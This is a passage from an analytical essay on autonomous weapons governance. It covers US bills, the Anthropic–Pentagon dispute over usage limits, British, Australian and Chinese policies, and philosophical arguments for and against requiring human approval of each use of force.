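The HALO Act also has a rule for jamming. If an uncrewed weapon loses its link, it must not select and engage individual targets, groups or types of target that an authorised operator hasn't "previously selected". A drone could continue towards a tank that its pilot had marked. The rule is less clear for a drone sent to hunt tanks in general. A strict reading would require the drone to stop because nobody selected the individual tank, while a looser one would let it continue because the operator selected the type "tank" before launch. A Harpy operates without a link from the start, so the choice of reading could decide whether the US military may use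 weapons like it at all.

The bill would also narrow the exemption for defensive weapons. A supervised system protecting a base would need senior review if its engagement zone included a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. The bill is weaker on human review, since tests only "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Changing "may" to "shall" would make it mandatory to test one of the main conditions for effective oversight.

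The HALO Act refers to AI that recommends or ranks targets, but covers it only as part of a weapon system. It exempts from its main requirements systems that aren't weapons and systems whose sole purpose is to identify possible targets. The bill would therefore probably not cover Maven.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would address this gap. It classes intelligence fusion and target recommendation for lethal operations as "high-consequence" uses of AI. Before deployment, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that the system met the bill's conditions, which include realistic testing, a legal review, documented failure modes, and logs good enough for an investigation. The department would also normally have to notify Congress 15 days before it first deployed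 a high-consequence category of AI.

These conditions would have been useful for Maven, because the military has been unable to establish what role the system played in a particular strike. However, they would not have kept the Minab file up to date.

| Proposal | Human role | Targeting software | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO Act | Designated commander has ultimate control | Mostly exempt unless part of a weapon | Sent to Senate committee on 8 June |
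| Gillibrand's bill | Senior official approves the system before deployment | Covered | Sent to Senate committee on 2 June |
| Senate defence bill, with Kelly's provision | Personnel exercise judgment and ultimate responsibility | Covers military AI as well as weapons | On the Senate calendar since 15 June |
| House defence bill | Policy identifies who authorises, supervises and stops force | Covers AI-enabled systems that use force | Passed by the House |

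MeriTalk reported that the House committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June. The full House had passed it by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's text.

Negotiators then produced a compromise text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported the agreement the next day. At that point, the bill still needed the approval of both chambers and the president's signature.

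The procurement and research parts of the compromise bill include standards for automatic defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. None of their section headings refers to human judgment over the use of force. Rules on human judgment could be in a later part of the bill, so these headings don't show whether the negotiators kept the Senate's framework, chose the House's shorter version or dropped both.

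### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to field these weapons faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin initial operations by October 2027 under a four-star officer. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

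The command could improve oversight by giving every service the same training and the same way of recording failures. It also risks a conflict of interest, because its approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces rapidly. If it also gained the power to buy weapons and write doctrine for their use, the people under pressure to field a drone would help decide what counts as adequate training for its operators. The directive's senior reviewers would still be outside the command, which is a good reason to keep their review in any new version of the directive.

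### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits in its contract. Anthropic did this with Claude, and its disagreement with the Pentagon became public in February 2026. The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

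Anthropic accepted most military uses of Claude but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human involved, but wrote that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence. He also accepted that military decisions belong to the government, not private companies.

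The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He also said the department would not let any company dictate the terms on which it makes operational decisions.

The phrase "without human involvement" can mean different things, so the Pentagon and Anthropic agreed less about weapons than they may seem to have. A person chooses the area and launches a Harpy, so the Pentagon could say that a human was involved. By Amodei's description, it is fully autonomous because it selects and engages the radar by itself. Directive 3000.09 permits such weapons after review, so a promise to follow existing policy wouldn't have given Anthropic the limit it wanted.

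The government has a strong argument about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. A supplier also can't foresee every emergency, and its restrictions can fail at a bad moment. In the planning test described earlier, a content filter cut off Claude's briefs mid-sentence without explanation. An officer who needed such a brief during an attack would have good reason to object to a filter someone else controlled.

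Anthropic's best argument is that it knows more than its customer about how it trained the model and what it tested. A supplier can say what its product can't safely do without taking over military command. Government policy can also change quickly, as the order to update the directive shows. But contract limits are a weak substitute for law, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that doesn't impose them. The supplier also may not be able to tell how soldiers use its model on a classified network.

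Under a more sensible division, the supplier would document which uses it has tested, and the government would decide which uses to allow and would test any that the supplier hasn't. A company could still refuse a sale. This division would not guarantee that the government tested properly, so the requirements in the congressional bills matter whichever side wins the dispute.

After the talks failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. These were interim rulings on whether the government could penalise Anthropic in this way, and they did not decide who should set limits on military AI.

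NSPM-11 strengthened the government's position in June. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade, or materially change an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with the memorandum. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the contract rule as a requirement to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use, and says many observers see it as a response to the Anthropic case.

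The memorandum clearly applies to a supplier that switches off a system during a war. It less clearly applies to one that refuses a particular use before signing a contract, or sells a model trained to decline certain requests. Both prevent some uses, but the buyer can find out about them before anyone's life depends on the system. The government could reasonably treat these cases differently from a remote shutdown, though the wording doesn't require it to.

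### Britain, Australia and China

The British Ministry of Defence's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", but this can mean setting a weapon's operating limits in advance as well as supervising it in real time. In practice, the policy may permit much the same weapons as the American directive. The main difference is that the ministry's later rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), apply to AI across the department, so they also cover software that recommends targets.

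Australia described its approach in a 2019 working paper for the UN talks, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The paper treats control as a series of safeguards, including legal review, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures, so that control doesn't depend entirely on one person approving the final shot. This is a realistic account of how armed forces work, but the people responsible for each safeguard may rely on others to catch a mistake, as when an analyst assumes that somebody else has checked the date on a file.

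China's 2022 working paper for the same talks divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It counts a weapon as unacceptable only if the weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, has indiscriminate effects, and can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect. Because all five conditions are required, a weapon with a working off switch would not count as unacceptable. Neither would a Harpy, because it attacks a specific kind of radar and doesn't learn new abilities.

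The Chinese paper is a negotiating position, not an instruction to Chinese officers, so it contains little about how China tests or approves its own weapons. Under its proposal, acceptable weapons would remain under human control and people would be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, that is stricter than the American directive, which allows a weapon to keep operating after losing contact with its operator. None of the British, Australian and Chinese texts requires a person to approve each attack.

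## Should a human have to approve each use of force?

Some philosophers and campaigners want a stricter rule than any of these governments has adopted. They argue that a person should have to consider the particular target and approve the attack before a weapon uses force. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, proposed a treaty that would forbid taking a human life without an "informed and considered human decision" about that life.

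Three hypothetical cases help to show what such a rule would change:

- Six missiles approach a warship in open sea at 900 m/s. The radar detects them 27 km away, so the crew has 30 seconds, or five per missile.
- An armed drone is searching open country for enemy military vehicles when jamming cuts its radio link. It hasn't found one yet.
- Software rates 500 named people as members of an enemy armed group. Analysts approve or reject each name, and aircraft then bomb the people they approved.

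### Dignity

The argument from dignity is short:

1. Nobody may kill a person without considering whether to take that particular life.
2. A machine can't consider this. It can only match data to a stored description.
3. So nobody may let a machine choose whom to kill, even if it always chooses correctly.

This argument applies however good the software becomes. Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make such decisions well enough from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. He compares the second question to a trial, where due process gives a defendant the right to ask another person whether a rule fits the case. A program that always reached the correct verdict still wouldn't provide that right. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) reports that Human Rights Watch and Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, also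 appeal to dignity.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who also wants a ban, gives the best reply in *Robots and respect*. He points out that the argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, what counts as disrespect is largely a matter of convention. Artillery supports this reply, since a gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it, and few people think this wrongs the soldiers in a way that rifle fire would not.

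The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller goes further and denies that machines decide anything. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers that machines still change what people decide. This is true, since a commander who orders an attack on "any tank in the valley" makes a less specific decision than one who picks a particular tank. But so does a commander who orders the shelling of a whole map square, and armies did that long before AI.

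The argument is therefore a serious objection to weapons that target people, but a weak one to weapons that shoot down missiles. It also applies to some human approvals. Asaro writes that a person who has to authorise targets as they stream across a screen, with no time to think, may be "no better than an automaton".

### Responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He then argues as follows:

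1. A war can be just only if someone bears responsibility for the deaths in it. An army owes its enemies that much, and owes their families an answer about who killed them and why.
2. Unless they were negligent, the programmers aren't responsible, because a machine that learns can act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander isn't responsible if the machine really chose its own target.
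4. The machine isn't responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. So it is unjust to use such a machine.

Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, independent enough to escape the commander's full control but too young to take the blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony is plainly responsible for the killings carried out by the children his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed. Sending out a machine unfit for its task is negligent in the same way as giving a dangerous tool to someone unfit to use it.

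This reply is convincing for weapons that exist today. A drone that matches pictures of vehicles is much closer to artillery than to a child, and Sparrow accepted that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. He was writing about future machines with something like their own reasons for acting.

Some deaths may still be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller give the example of a well-built bridge that collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. Engineers and officials must set a proper standard and meet it, but they aren't to blame for every failure in conditions more extreme than it covers. For some products, a single failure doesn't even show whether the standard was met. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most 1 patient in 1,000, one patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug exceeds that limit.

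For weapons, this kind of standard requires a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake. An army that has used the weapon 50 times can't know whether it meets that standard, and anyone who approves it anyway should be held responsible for that choice.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a "blank check", in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility beforehand for whatever the machine does. The family of someone the machine kills would then at least know who is responsible, and the burden on that person is less unfair because they volunteered. But this does very little for the family if the person never faces a court.

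The argument still appears in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026), which quotes an old IBM training manual to the effect that a computer can't be accountable and so must never make a management decision. It follows that some person must answer for the attack, but that could be the person who chose the weapon's limits. Requiring a person to approve each attack also doesn't guarantee that the person is responsible for it. Sparrow himself asks whether a pilot is responsible for shooting at an aircraft that an AI has wrongly labelled as hostile, and an analyst who approves a target from a misleading summary is in much the same position.

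### Judgement

Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the proportionality rule requires a value judgement about each attack, and that current machines can't make it. So a person has to judge every attack that might harm civilians.

One reply is that a weapon never has to weigh harm to civilians if it breaks off whenever it detects one. Sari similarly argues that a weapon can comply with the law on doubt. Attackers must treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure, and a weapon can do this by holding fire whenever its confidence is too low. Both safeguards depend on the weapon's perception, so if its classifier is 99% confident that a farm vehicle is a rocket launcher, the rule on doubt will not stop the attack.

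People are harder to classify than vehicles. Asaro uses the Red Cross guidance on when civilians lose their protection by joining the fighting. Under that guidance, the act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be done in support of one side. A man who shoots at looters to protect his family may meet the first two conditions but not the third. An observer can't tell him from a fighter without understanding why he is shooting.

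In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement from experience. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

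Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have prevented this, but he would not let software make the decision. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt, or planting a bomb. He argues that AI can calculate probabilities without understanding which is true. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, in open ocean and in controlled airspace.

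Ramos's story is better evidence for machine warnings than for human approval, since a trained officer approved that attack and was wrong. It makes a stronger case for human approval on the question of responsibility, because Ramos told his commander at once that the decision had been his, which software could not have done.

### One mistake, many weapons

Suppose an army releases 100 drones with the same software, which mistakes one model of ambulance for a rocket launcher. If each drone meets such an ambulance in its first ten minutes, the army could destroy 100 ambulances before anyone examines the first wreck. A person who had to approve each attack might notice the red cross in the first picture and warn everyone else. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists failures that cascade at machine speed among the military reasons for a ban. Asaro's civilian parallel is the "flash crash" of 6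 May 2010, when automated trading accelerated a 1,000-point fall in the Dow Jones share index.

An army can limit this danger without having a person approve each use of force. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced automatic trading halts rather than requiring a person to approve every trade. Similarly, an army could release five drones and check what they hit before releasing more, so the same fault would destroy at most five ambulances. Human approvals can also fail together, since ten analysts who rely on the same outdated file may all approve a strike on the same school.

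This argument supports a limit on how many attacks the same software can make before somebody checks the results. Requiring a human to approve each attack is one such limit, and probably the slowest.

### Too little time, or no link

Missile defence is the simplest argument against the rule. The warship's crew has five seconds per missile, which isn't long enough for a person to assess it, and a missile that gets through may kill hundreds of sailors. Requiring approval for each shot would therefore lead to more deaths. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that combat would come to leave people too little time to make some decisions.

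A defender of human approval can accept this exception because the gun shoots at missiles, which have nobody on board. But the exception needs a clear boundary, since the same argument from speed could justify firing back automatically at the launcher, which has a crew and may be parked beside a house. Unlike interception, returning fire can often wait for a person to approve it.

Jamming is harder to deal with. If a rule requires approval over a link, an enemy can disable the weapon by jamming the link. Soldiers who depend on that weapon may ignore the rule. Horowitz told Schneider that the ability to finish an attack without a link is becoming "an absolute necessity" for armies that face heavy jamming.

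Much depends on when the person must approve the use of force. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. According to Tan, the drones could still adjust their route, identify and prioritise targets, and explode on impact after losing the signal. The operators had approved a group of aircraft, and the software could select which ones to hit.

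Suppose jamming cuts the link to 60 of 100 drones, 40 of them after a pilot has marked a vehicle as the target and 20 before. A rule that requires a working link until impact would stop all 60, while a rule that requires a person to have approved the target would stop only the 20 that would have to select their own. The second rule weakens the attack much less, but someone may walk up to a marked vehicle after the link fails, when the pilot can no longer call off the strike.

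### Fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. About 10% reported having mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. His argument can be put in three steps:

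1. Fear, anger and a wish for revenge cause soldiers to harm civilians.
2. A machine has none of these, doesn't need to protect itself, and can hold fire until it is more certain.
3. So a good enough machine could harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, and armies might then have a duty to use it.

Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors, combine information faster, and record violations by soldiers fighting beside them. Machines might avoid fitting new information to existing expectations, a habit he thinks contributed to the Vincennes disaster.

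The survey is disturbing, but it measures attitudes and mistreatment, not how often soldiers shoot the wrong person. A machine that feels no anger can still mistake a rake for a rifle. Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that organised killing can do moral damage even without rage. In their view, authorisation and routine help to dehumanise both the victims and those who kill them.

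Arkin's proposals in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* are cautious. He describes a prototype that his laboratory had tested only in simulation, and lists recognising wounded or surrendering soldiers among the unsolved problems. He wants lethal autonomous systems used only in narrow situations, alongside soldiers, and supports a moratorium until they meet international standards.

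More importantly, Arkin compares a machine with a soldier under fire, but the person who approves an attack may be in a headquarters, in no danger, and able only to accept or reject what the machine proposes. If the machine proposes 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 30% of the wrong ones leaves 14. The same reviewer might also reject 5% of the 980 correct ones, which is 49 lawful targets. A reviewer who can only veto can cause delay and missed targets, but can't add a wrong target to the list. Even if Arkin is right about soldiers, it doesn't follow that removing the reviewer saves civilians.

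Delay can occasionally cause harm. If the target drives into a town during a ten-minute review, attacking it may be more dangerous than it would have been before the review. The reviewer should then reject the attack, but a tired reviewer might not.

### If opponents don't follow the rule

One argument against requiring human approval is based on competition. It holds that opponents will let their weapons attack without approval, that these weapons will be faster and harder to jam, and that an army that insists on approval will therefore lose. There is some evidence that opponents will let their weapons attack without approval. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States all refused to sign a declaration on military AI at a 2026 summit in Spain.

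Simpson and Müller reply that most states gave up anti-personnel landmines in a 1997 treaty, even though others could keep using them. They also think it is easier for a state to forgo a weapon before its security depends on it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and the example has become less encouraging because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, have recently left it.

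A better reply is that armies must follow some rules even when the enemy breaks them, such as the ban on shooting prisoners. If killing without individual approval is wrong in the same way, competition increases the military disadvantage of requiring approval but doesn't remove the obligation. If approval is only a means of reducing mistakes, that disadvantage matters a great deal. Competition also matters less where requiring approval causes little disadvantage, as when a staff has a day to check a name.

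### Positions in between

Few people in this debate want human approval for every shot or for none. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Horowitz and Kahn argue that autonomy is a matter of degree, which depends on how far a weapon can select and engage targets on its own and on how people choose to use it. They describe a long history of such weapons, including a bombsight that steered aircraft in the Second World War and bombs that guided themselves onto bridges in Vietnam.

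They are right that the technology varies by degree, but the law can still set a limit. Blood alcohol also varies by degree, and countries set a maximum for drivers. States could similarly require human approval if a weapon searches for longer than 30 minutes or attacks anything except radars and missiles.

One compromise is to require approval only for some targets, such as people or anything close to civilians. The Red Cross would go further and ban autonomous attacks on people. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* instead bases the need for human control on how uncertain an attack is. It contrasts two American mistakes, the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 1994 shooting down of two friendly helicopters over Iraq. The embassy attack should have involved little uncertainty, because the intended target was known and didn't move, whereas the helicopters were moving and unidentified.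 The article proposes keeping autonomous weapons out of highly uncertain attacks for now, and considers certifying weapons as an alternative to human control.

The embassy bombing also shows the weakness of a rule that reduces checks when people feel certain. The planners had the wrong building and greatly underestimated the uncertainty, so the rule would have reduced checks on that strike.

Another compromise is supervision, with a human on the loop. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that in combat, supervision becomes rubber-stamping because of automation bias and the machines' speed. Supervision is more realistic for a slow swarm with a reliable link than for a missile battery. A supervisor may also be able to stop a whole group of weapons after the first mistake, without assessing every target.

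The third compromise is for people to exercise control beforehand, by limiting a weapon's targets and where and when it can operate. Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement for the whole process of an attack, rather than fixate on what operators can do after they activate a weapon. Limits set beforehand work if people know the area well and it doesn't change much before the attack ends.

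Sari uses two Israeli weapons as models to show how much such limits depend on what the weapon recognises. The Harpy identifies a radar by the signal that makes it a target, and breaks off its attack if the radar switches off. The SPICE-250 bomb can learn what types of target look like, but the operator normally assigns it a particular target. Its maker says the user's policy determines whether the bomb may attack something else if it can't find that target. A weapon that searches an area for learned shapes needs tighter limits than a Harpy, because a civilian lorry is much more likely to look like a military one than to transmit like an air-defence radar.

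Sari would decide the human role case by case. If people can feasibly check a target, and can do so more reliably than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets generally requires a human check. If waiting for one would destroy the military advantage and the machine is reliable enough, the law allows the machine to check the target instead, provided that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

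This fits the law's wording and avoids absurd results at sea. Its weak point is the word "feasible", because an army can make checking infeasible by its own choices. For example, it might buy software that proposes more targets than its reviewers can carefully check, and not hire more reviewers. Judgments of what was feasible should therefore take into account buying and hiring decisions made months earlier.

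### The positions applied to the three cases

| Position | Ship under missile attack | Drone that has lost its link | List of named people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every use of force | Approve each shot in five seconds | Stop, because nobody has approved a vehicle | Approve each name and each strike |
| Approve only attacks on people or near civilians | Fire without approval | Attack military vehicles if no civilians are near | Approve each name and each strike |
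| Supervise and stop | Fire unless the crew switches the gun off | Stop, because nobody can supervise | Strike unless an analyst objects |
| Set limits beforehand | Fire at objects that fit a set height, speed and course | Attack set types of vehicle within a set area and time | Strike anyone whose file meets set conditions |
| Leave it to the machine if it performs better | Fire if tests support it | Attack if tests in similar country support it | Strike if the list has proved more accurate than people |

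Letting the ship's gun fire on its own within limits is sensible under almost every position. The limits should include altitude as well as speed, because an airliner and a slower anti-ship missile can fly at similar speeds, but the airliner is thousands of metres up and the missile may be a few metres above the waves. A friendly aircraft landing on a nearby carrier is also low and approaching, so somebody who knows the flight schedule has to be able to switch the gun off. Thirty seconds is enough time to make one decision about the gun, but not a separate decision about each of six missiles.

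The drone is the hardest of the three cases. Strict approval and supervision both require it to stop, and the vehicles it would have destroyed may then attack someone. Prior limits allow it to continue. That seems defensible if people checked the area shortly before launch and found almost no civilian traffic, the target is a tank or rocket launcher, and the search lasts 20 minutes, but it isn't if the drone may attack any lorry for six hours. Ramos doesn't settle the case, because open country is less cluttered than a city street but much more cluttered than the sky.

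Surrender remains a problem even within tight limits. A drone trained to recognise rocket launchers may attack one even after its crew has climbed out and waved a white flag. An artillery shell already in the air would also kill them, but it lands within about a minute, while the drone can arrive 20 minutes after the last human decision. An army that lets the drone continue should at least test whether it breaks off its attack when a crew abandons its vehicle.

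Approval makes the most sense for the list of names, because nobody has to act within seconds and jamming a drone doesn't stop an analyst from opening a file. But a rule that merely requires "human approval" would change nothing, because analysts already approve each name. They could still spend 20 seconds on each one, as Abraham's sources described in Gaza.

The law already requires more than that. Sari cites Danish and Norwegian military manuals under which putting someone on an approved list doesn't fulfill the duty to verify the target. The army must have current information and keep reassessing it until the attack. The Norwegian manual requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of them. Under the American manual, being a man of military age isn't enough by itself to justify an attack, but the main check on Lavender's names was reportedly whether the target was male.

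A useful rule would require two approvals. First, an analyst would examine the evidence that the proposed target belongs to an armed group. Later, someone would confirm that the target is at the place about to be bombed and judge who else is there. Setting limits beforehand is a poor substitute for these approvals, since a file can meet every condition and still describe a different man with the same name.

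Most definitions of autonomous weapons exclude software that lists targets for a person to choose from, because the person makes the choice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system. That could bring the software that produces the list under the rules for testing and review, but it would also cover a lot of ordinary office software unless the definition were narrow.

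### Facts and values

Many of the disputes about whether a human should approve each use of force are about facts that an army could measure, such as how often a drone mistakes a lorry for a launcher in a given kind of terrain, how many wrong names analysts reject when they have 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds, and how often jamming cuts the link before a pilot has chosen a target. Whether rivals would accept a rule is also a factual matter, though no test can settle it beforehand. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, describes the debate as a clash between people who put military strength first and people who put legal and moral principles first, which is true of part of it.

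Disagreements about values would remain even if these facts were known. If reliable records showed that a weapon acting alone killed half as many civilians as soldiers did in similar fights, and that adding a human approver made no difference, Arkin thinks this could create a duty to use the weapon. Asaro would still object, because no human had considered the lives it took. Simpson and Müller would ask who bears the remaining risk, since a lower total doesn't make it fair to impose more danger on people who gain nothing from the weapon.

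Ramos's position rests partly on an empirical claim, that AI can't acquire the judgement close combat requires. He would therefore probably doubt that such records could ever exist for a city street. If they did, he would have to decide whether he wanted human judgement for its results or for its own sake.

People's reasons for requiring approval affect how much human control they demand. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* that some arguments from moral duty lead to especially strict versions of meaningful human control. Someone who wants approval only to catch mistakes can drop the requirement where it catches none, but someone who wants it out of respect for the target has to keep it, even if each approval takes an hour and never changes the outcome.

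People who agree on all of this can still disagree about who should bear the risk. If a ship's captain waits to be certain that an approaching object is a missile, the delay endangers the crew, but firing earlier could kill people in an aircraft. Better sensors shorten the time in which the captain has to choose, but they don't determine how long the crew should remain in danger to reduce the risk of killing a stranger.
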